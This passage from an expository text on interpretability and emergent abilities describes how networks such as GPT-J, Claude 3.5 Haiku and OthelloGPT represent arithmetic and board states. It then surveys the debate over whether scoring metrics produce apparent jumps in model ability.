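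The researchers attribute the shift to *weight decay*, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Solving all the problems with waves takes smaller weights than memorising the answers, so weight decay favours the waves once they exist. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint did not grok. With enough training data, the delay vanished, and the losses on seen and unseen problems dropped together.

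A sudden change in a score can therefore have a gradual cause. But calculating the restricted loss requires knowing which five waves the finished network uses, so it helps explain the jump afterward but is little help in predicting it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so there is less reason to expect a tidy method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they built a stand-in for the model with 30 million artificial *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable pattern, and traced which features influenced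 which. They tested their conclusions by altering activations in the real model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computes the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate is good enough if it is off by less than 5. The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

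The last digit comes from a stored table, much as people remember that 6 + 9 is 15. Nothing in the tracing corresponds to carrying a 1 into the tens column. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The internal features for that answer were the same as before.

The model's explanation of how it adds doesn't match its method because it learned the two in different ways. It learned to describe arithmetic from texts in which people describe it. It learned to do arithmetic because training strengthened whatever weights made correct answers more likely, and nothing forced the description to match. The explanation is therefore good evidence of how schools teach addition but almost no evidence of how the model adds. This conclusion is limited to cases like this one, where the model answers in one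 step. If a model writes out the carrying before it answers, the written digits become part of its input and can affect the result.

The last-digit feature was also useful outside written sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one that handles 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only remembers sums it has read.

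These examples are selected successes. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then their diagrams capture only a small part of what goes on in the model.

### Heuristics and helices

Two other studies of addition seem to contradict each other, even though they cover some of the same models. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models with 6 to 70 billion weights. In each, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to account for most of the performance.

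Many of these neurons each follow a crude rule. In the problem 226 − 68, one of them activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Others respond to different features, such as the first number being even. No single neuron picks out 158, but their small contributions add up to give it the highest score. The researchers could sort 91% of the important neurons into types like these, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

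They then switched off one type of neuron at a time. On problems where that type's rule should apply, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It didn't fall further partly because other rules favoured the same answer. Problems that a model got wrong had, on average, more applicable rules than those it got right, but the rules pushed less strongly towards the correct answer. The 91% figure deserves some caution because people chose the categories by looking at the neurons, and a neuron could qualify by matching a rule only partially.

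Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something much closer to the modular network. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Inside the models, a number *a* is described quite well by nine quantities, which are *a* itself and a cosine and a sine with each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point that moves steadily forward while circling traces a helix, and these quantities form a helix with four circles instead of one. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the position on the one with period 2 separates odd from even. These periods reflect the way people write numbers, whereas the modular network could have used almost any frequencies.

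To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a problem other than *a* + *b* and replaced its activations for the first number with the helix for *a*. This raised the score of the answer to *a* + *b* by 7.21. Inserting the true activations for *a* raised it by 8.34, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no real effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

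Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, like the modular network. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers turn that into an answer. They could not isolate the combining step. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities, but say that rotation may be one of several methods. Even one-layer networks trained on modular addition sometimes learn a different method. The helix also did worse than a general-purpose statistical summary of the same activations on multiplication, integer division and a simple equation, so it probably does not fully describe how these models represent numbers.

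The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The helix describes how the model stores numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. For example, a neuron that reads the circle with period 10 can be active for every sum that ends in 5, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a last-digit heuristic. A neuron that reads the straight line and the slowest circle can be active for a range of results. The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude are also consistent with this, since the line is useful for estimating size and the fast circles for finding last digits.

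Researchers still disagree about how models get from *a* and *b* to *a* + *b*. A model might use a trigonometric identity, which is one rule that covers every case, or a table of last digits with 55 entries, one for each unordered pair of digits. The helix experiments establish what the model represents before and after this step, but not how it performs the step, so Kantamneni and Tegmark go a little further than their evidence when they call the process an algorithm. The tracing of Claude favours a table, but Claude is a different model, and a tracing tool made of rarely active features could well split one smooth operation into separate entries.

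*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares models of different arithmetic ability. In the stronger models, attention moves information to where it is needed and the neuron layers combine it. The weaker models lack this division of labour, so it seems to be tied to arithmetic skill rather than to transformers in general. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines sums of several long numbers, which a model writes out piece by piece. Carrying is hard to avoid in these sums, since the correct digit at each position depends only on the total of its column and the carry from the column to its right. The model's activations form a pattern organised around the ten digits.

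### A board inside a move predictor

The model's input also explicitly contains everything it needs. In a board game, by contrast, a list of moves does not show the resulting position. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the game of Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as C5 and F4. The transformer never received the rules or a picture of the board.

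The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

The legal moves depend only on the current board and whose turn it is, so two games that reach the same position by different routes have the same possible continuations. Shalizi and Moore define a macro state as a group of past records that give the same predictions, so these two games belong to the same macro state. The network was trained only on move histories, so Li and colleagues checked whether it had learned to summarize them as a board position.

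They trained *probes*, small separate classifiers, to predict the state of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer of neurons got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% when the same kind of probe was used on an untrained network.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still has to remind researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network, because the network may not use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises another worry about this experiment, that a nonlinear probe may itself have computed the state of the board.

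Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal board by editing that board. They changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed) from 2.68 to 0.12 per position. For positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have seen such positions, so this is strong evidence that its predictions depend on an internal board.

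*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed the worry about the probe. The earlier linear probes had failed because the first team trained them to detect black and white, a coarse-graining that made sense to people watching the game. The network had learned a slightly different one. It predicts moves for both players, and it records each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe was right about 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for the old labels. A linear probe only computes weighted sums, so it is very unlikely to be working out which discs have flipped. Editing also became simpler. Adding one fixed set of numbers to the activations at each layer changed the colour of a disc, with 0.10 errors per position. Linear probes work even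 on a network with one layer, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023).

### Many local rules

The network represents the board internally, but it can't work out the position by updating it after each move, as a person would, because a game can last 60 moves and information passes through only eight layers.

In 2024, researchers who examined OthelloGPT's neurons found many small rules tied to particular squares. For instance, when someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, and it makes mistakes that later layers correct. Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in just three of the layers identify about three quarters of them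 almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm somewhere in the network, but their best guess was another bag of heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates the search for such neurons.

The network apparently also has ways to find legal moves without its internal board. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of the game, it often has the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full position. Late in the game, few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough. Yet editing the internal board still changed the predictions in late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the network apparently uses both the board and the simpler clues.

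These findings are compatible with an internal board, since the local rules describe how the network arrives at the representation that the editing experiments found. But they weaken the larger claim in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which treats the network as having a hidden internal model of both the board and the rules. The evidence for the board is good, but the network seems to have learned the rules separately for different parts of the board, even though Othello's rules are the same on every square and fit into a couple of sentences.

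The network may have needed a long list of rules. It has to check all the squares at once, so even one general rule would need a separate copy for each square and direction. A long list can also come from a short description, as Israeli and Goldenfeld's rule tables do. All 1,036 patterns follow from one sentence about trapping discs. Nobody has established whether the network's own list can be compressed as much.

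### Which level is simple

In all these cases the behaviour is simple to describe, and so is at least part of the representation. The modular network's representation has five angles, GPT-J's has nine quantities for each number, and the Othello network's has 64 squares, each in one of three states. These are macro variables because researchers who change them can predict what the network will do next.

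The computation that connects the variables is another matter. Only the modular network has a method that fits on a few lines, and it had one thing to learn and constant pressure to keep its weights small. The language models and the Othello network rely on crowds of overlapping rules. Krakauer and colleagues call this "Rube Goldberg logic", after the cartoonist who drew absurdly elaborate machines for trivial jobs, and quote Anthropic's researchers on "the massive complexity underlying the model's responses even in relatively simple contexts". (Whether a helix or a board counts as emergence in their sense is a separate argument.)

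Molecules in a gas are interchangeable and their individual motions average out, so engineers never have to examine single molecules to find the pressure in a tyre. The neurons in a neural network are specialised, and the network produces the right answer because many partial rules support it. This makes a simple description of the network's skill less reliable. If we say that GPT-J can add two-digit numbers, we correctly predict its answer to about four in five sums. Understanding its other answers requires examining the neurons.

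Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, when it was already fairly good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. They found that the model built up its final set of arithmetic rules gradually, with no sign of an earlier mechanism that the rules had replaced. Yet arithmetic is among the abilities whose benchmark scores have jumped from near zero to high accuracy between one model size and the next, even though a skill built this way ought to improve in small steps.

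## Sudden abilities and the effect of scoring

### From GPT-3 to a definition

OpenAI trained eight versions of its language model GPT-3, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced them, reports their scores on simple arithmetic. OpenAI tested each version on 2,000 problems of each kind. Every prompt contained 50 solved problems followed by a new one, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. The last column below gives scores on a word puzzle, in which a model had to turn a string such as "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably".

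| Weights | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Word puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 4.6% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 9.3% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% | 10.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 14.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 16.7% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 21.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 27.7% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 37.9% |

Accuracy on three-digit addition stayed below 1% as the models grew from 125 million weights to 6.7 billion. Doubling the size from there raised it to 8.4%, and the largest model solved four problems in five. Scores on the word puzzle rose much more evenly. Memorisation doesn't explain the correct sums, since the researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit test problems in the training text. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1.

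Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, called the addition curve a "hockey stick" and presented two others alongside it. One showed the scores of Gopher, a family of DeepMind models, on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, compared with 25% for guessing, while the one with 280 billion scored 60%. The other curve came from Google models that write programs. When their size rose from 68 to 138 billion weights, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Ganguli and colleagues considered these results consistent with smooth scaling laws because the loss averages over an enormous range of text, of which any single task is a tiny part.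 Performance on one task can therefore change abruptly while the loss changes smoothly, much as one day's weather varies more than a seasonal average.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases to illustrate its definition of an emergent ability. In its plots, performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance. In GPT-3, three-digit addition emerged at 13 billion weights and four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion. In Gopher, above-chance performance on a test of truthful answers emerged at 280 billion. The paper also lists techniques that help only large models. *Chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps, improved on direct answers to maths problems only in models with at least about 68 billion weights.

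One case on the list shows how wrong a forecast could be. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance with a single example in the prompt. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested training a model of about the same size with a different one. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, later rose well above chance at 540 billion weights.

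The definition combines two claims, which critics later named sharpness and unpredictability. A change can have either property without the other. Water starts to boil abruptly but at a known temperature, and a skill might improve slowly from a starting point that nobody foresaw.

The sizes on the list soon went out of date. Wei and colleagues reported 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, with 175 and 137 billion weights, were near chance while a PaLM model with 62 billion was above it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points to LLaMA-13B, which beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation because it had more training text and better filtering. The size needed for addition also fell. The Llama model with 8 billion weights that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested got 98% of sums of numbers below 100 right,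 whereas the GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion got 11.9% on two-digit addition. The prompts differed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A threshold of 13 billion weights therefore describes one family of models from 2020, and Wei and colleagues had said that the scale at which an ability emerges is not a fixed property of the ability.

### How exact scoring can produce a jump

A *metric* is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric had produced many of the reported jumps. Their derivation starts from the simplest scaling law for the loss per token of a model with N weights:

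loss = (N₀/N)^α.

Because this loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, running it backwards gives the chance p of getting one token right:

p = exp(−(N₀/N)^α).

This rises smoothly towards 1 as models grow. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the metric is *exact match*, which awards a point only if every token is correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is about

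p^L = exp(−L(N₀/N)^α).

An alternative metric is the *edit distance*, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. For answers of the right length, it is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a five-token answer, the two metrics compare as follows.

| Chance of getting one token right | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
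|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model makes 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, but its exact-match score rises only from 0.03% to 3%, which is barely visible on a graph. A further rise from 0.5 to 0.8 removes another 1.5 mistakes per answer and raises the exact-match score by 30 percentage points.

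Errors are not independent, since a forgotten carry can make more than one digit wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that one step in their appendix is a very loose approximation, but they needed only the rough shape of the curve.

One can absorb the factor L in the formula into N₀, so a five-token answer has the same curve as a one-token answer, shifted to models 5^(1/α) times as large. On the logarithmic size axis that researchers normally use, a longer answer delays the rise without making it steeper. Whether the rise looks gradual or sudden then depends on how many models researchers trained in the size range where it happens. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion weights, and Schaeffer and colleagues count such gaps among the causes of apparent jumps.

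Small test sets make gradual progress even harder to see. If p is 0.25, a model gives a perfect five-token answer about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 problems, it will score zero about nine times in ten, and a reader will conclude that it can't do the task. The same 100 answers contain 500 tokens, of which about 125 are right, so the edit distance would show the progress immediately. Exact match can show it too, given enough attempts. PassUntil keeps drawing answers from a model until one passes, which lets it measure very low success rates. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil's resolution as effectively infinite.

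GPT-3's published scores allow a rough check of the formula, which implies that the negative logarithm of accuracy should follow a power law in N. For three-digit addition, this quantity is 4.7 at 6.7 billion weights, 2.5 at 13 billion and 0.22 at 175 billion. A single power law with an exponent of about 0.95 fits all three. But a power law fitted to the six smallest versions has an exponent of only about 0.08 and predicts an accuracy of roughly 3% for the largest model, which scored 80%. Those six versions got between 3 and 18 answers right out of 2,000, and many of those may have been lucky guesses of about the right size. Their accuracy on individual digits could still have been improving smoothly, but applying the right formula to their exact-match scores would not have predicted the jump.

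### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could query in early 2023. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped at the largest model. When the researchers rescored the same answers by edit distance, the scores improved steadily with model size. They then generated more problems and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

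The rescoring is the cleanest part of this test, because the model's outputs stay fixed and only the metric changes. It is less certain that the improvement is smooth, because the four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, and four points can hardly distinguish a smooth curve from one with a bend. Edit distance can also improve even if a model still can't add. A model with only the size-estimating path of Claude 3.5 Haiku would get the leading digits right and earn most of the partial credit, but almost never produce a correct sum.

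The second test used BIG-Bench, a benchmark of over 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. To find candidate jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the difference between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical change in score from one model to the next. A curve that is flat except for one leap gets a high value. High values appeared under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases. These were exact match and the *multiple-choice grade*, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

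The 92% would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since widely used metrics will account for many examples of any pattern. The benchmark's size raises another doubt about the claimed abilities. With 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations in which to look for a jump, and a few could appear by chance alone.

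Jumps on multiple-choice tests need a different explanation from jumps in arithmetic. An answer such as "B" is a single token, so L is 1 and p^L is just p. The discontinuity comes from the grading. If the probability of the right option in a two-option question rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the grade changes from 0 to 1. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and the average jumps only if many grades change at about the same model size. Nothing in the scoring rule makes that happen. Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact match could disguise steady improvement on long answers, but they called that explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred in classification tasks.

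Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the *Brier score*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The jumps disappeared, though Du and colleagues later disputed what that meant.

In the third test, they tried to create jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They first used a family of small networks that compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers instead counted the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear suddenly. A second family, which classified handwritten characters, improved steadily on single characters but showed a sudden ability when it earned a point only for classifying several in a row correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)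 treats this as a general mechanism by which a threshold can turn any smoothly improving quantity into an apparent jump.

The image experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump, but not that it did so in any particular language task. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that "nothing in this paper should be interpreted as claiming" that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. They concluded that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, a much milder claim than the paper's title suggests.

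### Does partial credit matter?

Wei replied later in 2023, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people often want an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any rule for giving them partial credit would be arbitrary.

This is right about usefulness, but it doesn't rebut the claim about causes, because a score can matter a great deal and still give a misleading picture of how the model changed. A bridge that is one metre short is useless to drivers, but that doesn't mean the last metre takes a different kind of engineering.

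Wei's second point is stronger. A smooth substitute metric would be valuable if it predicted when the exact score would start to rise, and in 2023 Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In the 2022 paper, loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among small models whose accuracy stayed at chance, but Wei and colleagues could not use this improvement to predict where accuracy would start to rise. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites later work that does forecast some benchmarks from smooth measures, which somewhat weakens the objection.

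Some jumps also remained under smoother metrics. On a task that involved converting the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, Wei found a large kink in the loss itself. Other BIG-Bench metrics that award partial credit rose sharply at the same model size as exact match.

Critics had also blamed the graphs, which usually plot size on a logarithmic axis. Wei redrew the arithmetic plot on a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion weights was still visible. Wei granted that testing more sizes between these might well show a slope instead of a leap. The scores below the threshold would still be flat, however, and extending a flat line would not predict the rise. Wei added that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its computing power, but that other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half of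 GPT-4's. This reply concedes much of the claim that abilities appear sharply and defends the claim that they are unpredictable, which is probably easier to defend.

### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues questioned whether model size belonged on the horizontal axis, and plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with a quarter of Gopher's weights, took about as much computation to train as Gopher.

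They trained three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the same basic architecture. On twelve benchmarks, models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

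Eight of the benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart (C-Eval), a set of school maths problems (GSM8K), and its Chinese translation. Scores on these four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.11. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on any of the four.

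Scoring doesn't easily account for this pattern. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a small test set doesn't explain it. RACE, a reading test, has a similar multiple-choice format and is graded in the same way, but scores on it improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference, because RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires outside knowledge. They also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. On both metrics, there was still a stretch with no real improvement, and it ended at the same loss.

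They didn't do this for the maths problems, where the scoring argument ought to apply most strongly. A model solves those by writing out several steps, and it gets a point only if the final answer is right. Its chance of getting a point is roughly the product of its chances of getting each step right, so the flat stretch in the scores could still occur while the model slowly improves at each step.

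Beyond the threshold, scores climbed gradually. What Du and colleagues found is thus a bend in the curve, with a clear starting point and no leap. They propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. A scaling law then turns the loss threshold η into a size threshold. If the loss of a model with N weights is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no amount of growth removes, the ability should appear at

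N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Better use of data changes the constants and so lowers the model size at which the ability appears. This fits the fact that smaller models have overtaken GPT-3.

The 2.2 threshold is informative within Du and colleagues' own family of models, but a loss of 2.2 in another company's model doesn't show whether that model can pass MMLU. Loss is an average per token, and tokenizers divide text differently. If another tokenizer divided the same text into 20% more tokens, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of 1.83. Loss also depends on the text. A corpus full of repetitive web pages is easier to predict than one full of poetry, so a low loss on it is weaker evidence of the model's ability. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing models on a shared set of texts, with an adjustment for vocabulary.

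### When a better Brier score means nothing

The dispute over multiple-choice tests depends on a detail of the Brier score. For each question, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and that option's true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. These sums are averaged over all questions, and a lower score is better.

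Du and colleagues compare two models that give the same probabilities whatever the question. The first always gives option A a probability of 1. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, its Brier score is 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. The second gives every option a probability of 0.25, so its score on every question is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. The Brier score can therefore halve without a model learning anything that links a question to its answer.

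A Brier score can therefore fall just because a model has stopped being confident without reason. On a test like this one, the score is evidence of knowledge only if it is below 0.75. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the score fell before the threshold but stayed at or above 0.75 until the loss reached about 2.2.

They then reexamined the LaMDA result. The published Brier scores looked too low to be ordinary sums, so they guessed that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If so, a model that spreads its probability evenly across the options would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA does better. The smaller models' smooth improvement would then only take them from worse than an even spread to about as good as one.

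Likelihood has a similar weakness. A model may give the correct option a higher probability because it has learned what answers to such questions look like, which makes the wrong options more probable too. Du and colleagues note that Mengzhou Xia and colleagues had observed the probabilities of correct and wrong options rising together for most of a training run and separating only near the end. A smooth curve for the correct option alone would hide the point at which the model starts to distinguish it from the wrong ones.

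Exact match is still a poor measure of gradual progress, but a continuous metric needs a baseline showing how a model without the skill would score. It also needs to measure the skill itself rather than the model's confidence or the format of its answers.

### Progress that cancels out

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, built a variant of the Brier score based only on the correct option's share of the probability given to the listed options, so how a model divides the rest among the wrong options no longer matters. This reduces the problem without removing it, because a model that always picks A still scores worse than one that spreads its probability evenly. When they applied the variant to 56 language models, question answering in Persian, one of the original emergent abilities, now improved smoothly, but scores on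 MMLU and the BIG-Bench arithmetic task still rose sharply.

To find out why average performance looked flat until models reached a threshold size and then rose sharply, researchers sorted the questions by how well models below the threshold had done on them. On the hardest group, performance got worse with size before it got better. On the easiest group, it improved, declined and then improved again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average looked flat. The sharp rise began when performance improved on both groups.

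One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question didn't include the word "doesn't", and only 0.18 to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". A model that knew somewhat more physics would choose the wrong answer more often, until it also learned to handle the negation.

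The sorting method calls for some caution, because "easy" here means only that small models tended to favour the right option. One question in the easiest group asks roughly how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The options were listed as 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and small models gave them average probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, respectively. That looks more like a bias towards the first option, or towards large numbers, than historical knowledge. Part of the rise and fall on easy questions could come from such biases growing and then giving way to real knowledge. Even so, a flat average can hide changes. Averaging over questions is a form of coarse-graining, and here it discards two trends in opposite directions.

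### Which jumps remain

Researchers still describe the outcome of this dispute differently. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* summarises the 2023 work as showing that apparent emergence largely disappears under continuous metrics. Barez and colleagues, in their survey of November 2026, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases and not others. They point to sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during a single training run. Wu is also a lead author of the survey, so it is not an independent assessment of Wu and Lo's results. But Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with models they trained themselves, and the survey's conclusion fits the evidence better than the *Forecasting* paper's summary does.

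Given the scoring argument, a jump in exact-match scores on long answers, measured across a few widely spaced models, is no longer good evidence that anything changed abruptly in the models. GPT-3's arithmetic results are of this kind, and for them the argument fits the gradual learning that Nikankin and colleagues saw inside Pythia. MMLU is much harder to explain this way. Its answers are one token long, the test is large, and both teams that rescored it with continuous metrics still found a flat stretch followed by a rise.

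A curve's smoothness is also a poor guide to what happens inside a network. Loss is a continuous metric, yet it fell steeply when the modular addition network grokked, long after the network had begun to form the waves that caused the drop. Conversely, many small abrupt changes at different times would add up to a smooth curve. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism, and rescoring the outputs cannot answer it.

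*From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends several checks before anyone claims that an ability is emergent. Researchers should use a continuous score where they can, separate questions by difficulty, and look for internal measures that change before the score jumps. They should also vary the prompt and try removing its examples, because a model that scores at chance may have the skill but fail to show it.

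## Abilities a model has but does not show

A model can fail an arithmetic test because it can't add, or because it doesn't identify the prompt as an addition problem. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, which is having an ability, from *performance*, which is using it in a particular situation. *Elicitation* is getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting or further training.

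Poor elicitation could explain why so many unrelated abilities seemed to appear in models of similar size. Suppose a model answers correctly only if it understands the task from the prompt and has the skill to do it. If the two are independent, its expected score is the product of their probabilities. Suppose the probability of understanding the prompt format is 2%, 10%, 40% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. A skill that stays at 60% then produces scores of about 1%, 6%, 24% and 54%. Every other skill tested in that format follows a curve of the same shape, so one general improvement looks like many new abilities appearing together.

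### What a test demands besides the skill

Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required speech would miss what they know. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) looks for the same problem in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. It compares a more demanding test with a less demanding one for each of four abilities.

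In the demanding version of the grammar test, Hu and Frank showed a model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked it to reply with the number of the more correct one. In the other version, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. For word prediction, they either asked the model which word was likely to come next or measured the probability it gave to the right word. In two kinds of reasoning problem, the model had to either write the answer or only favour it over listed alternatives.

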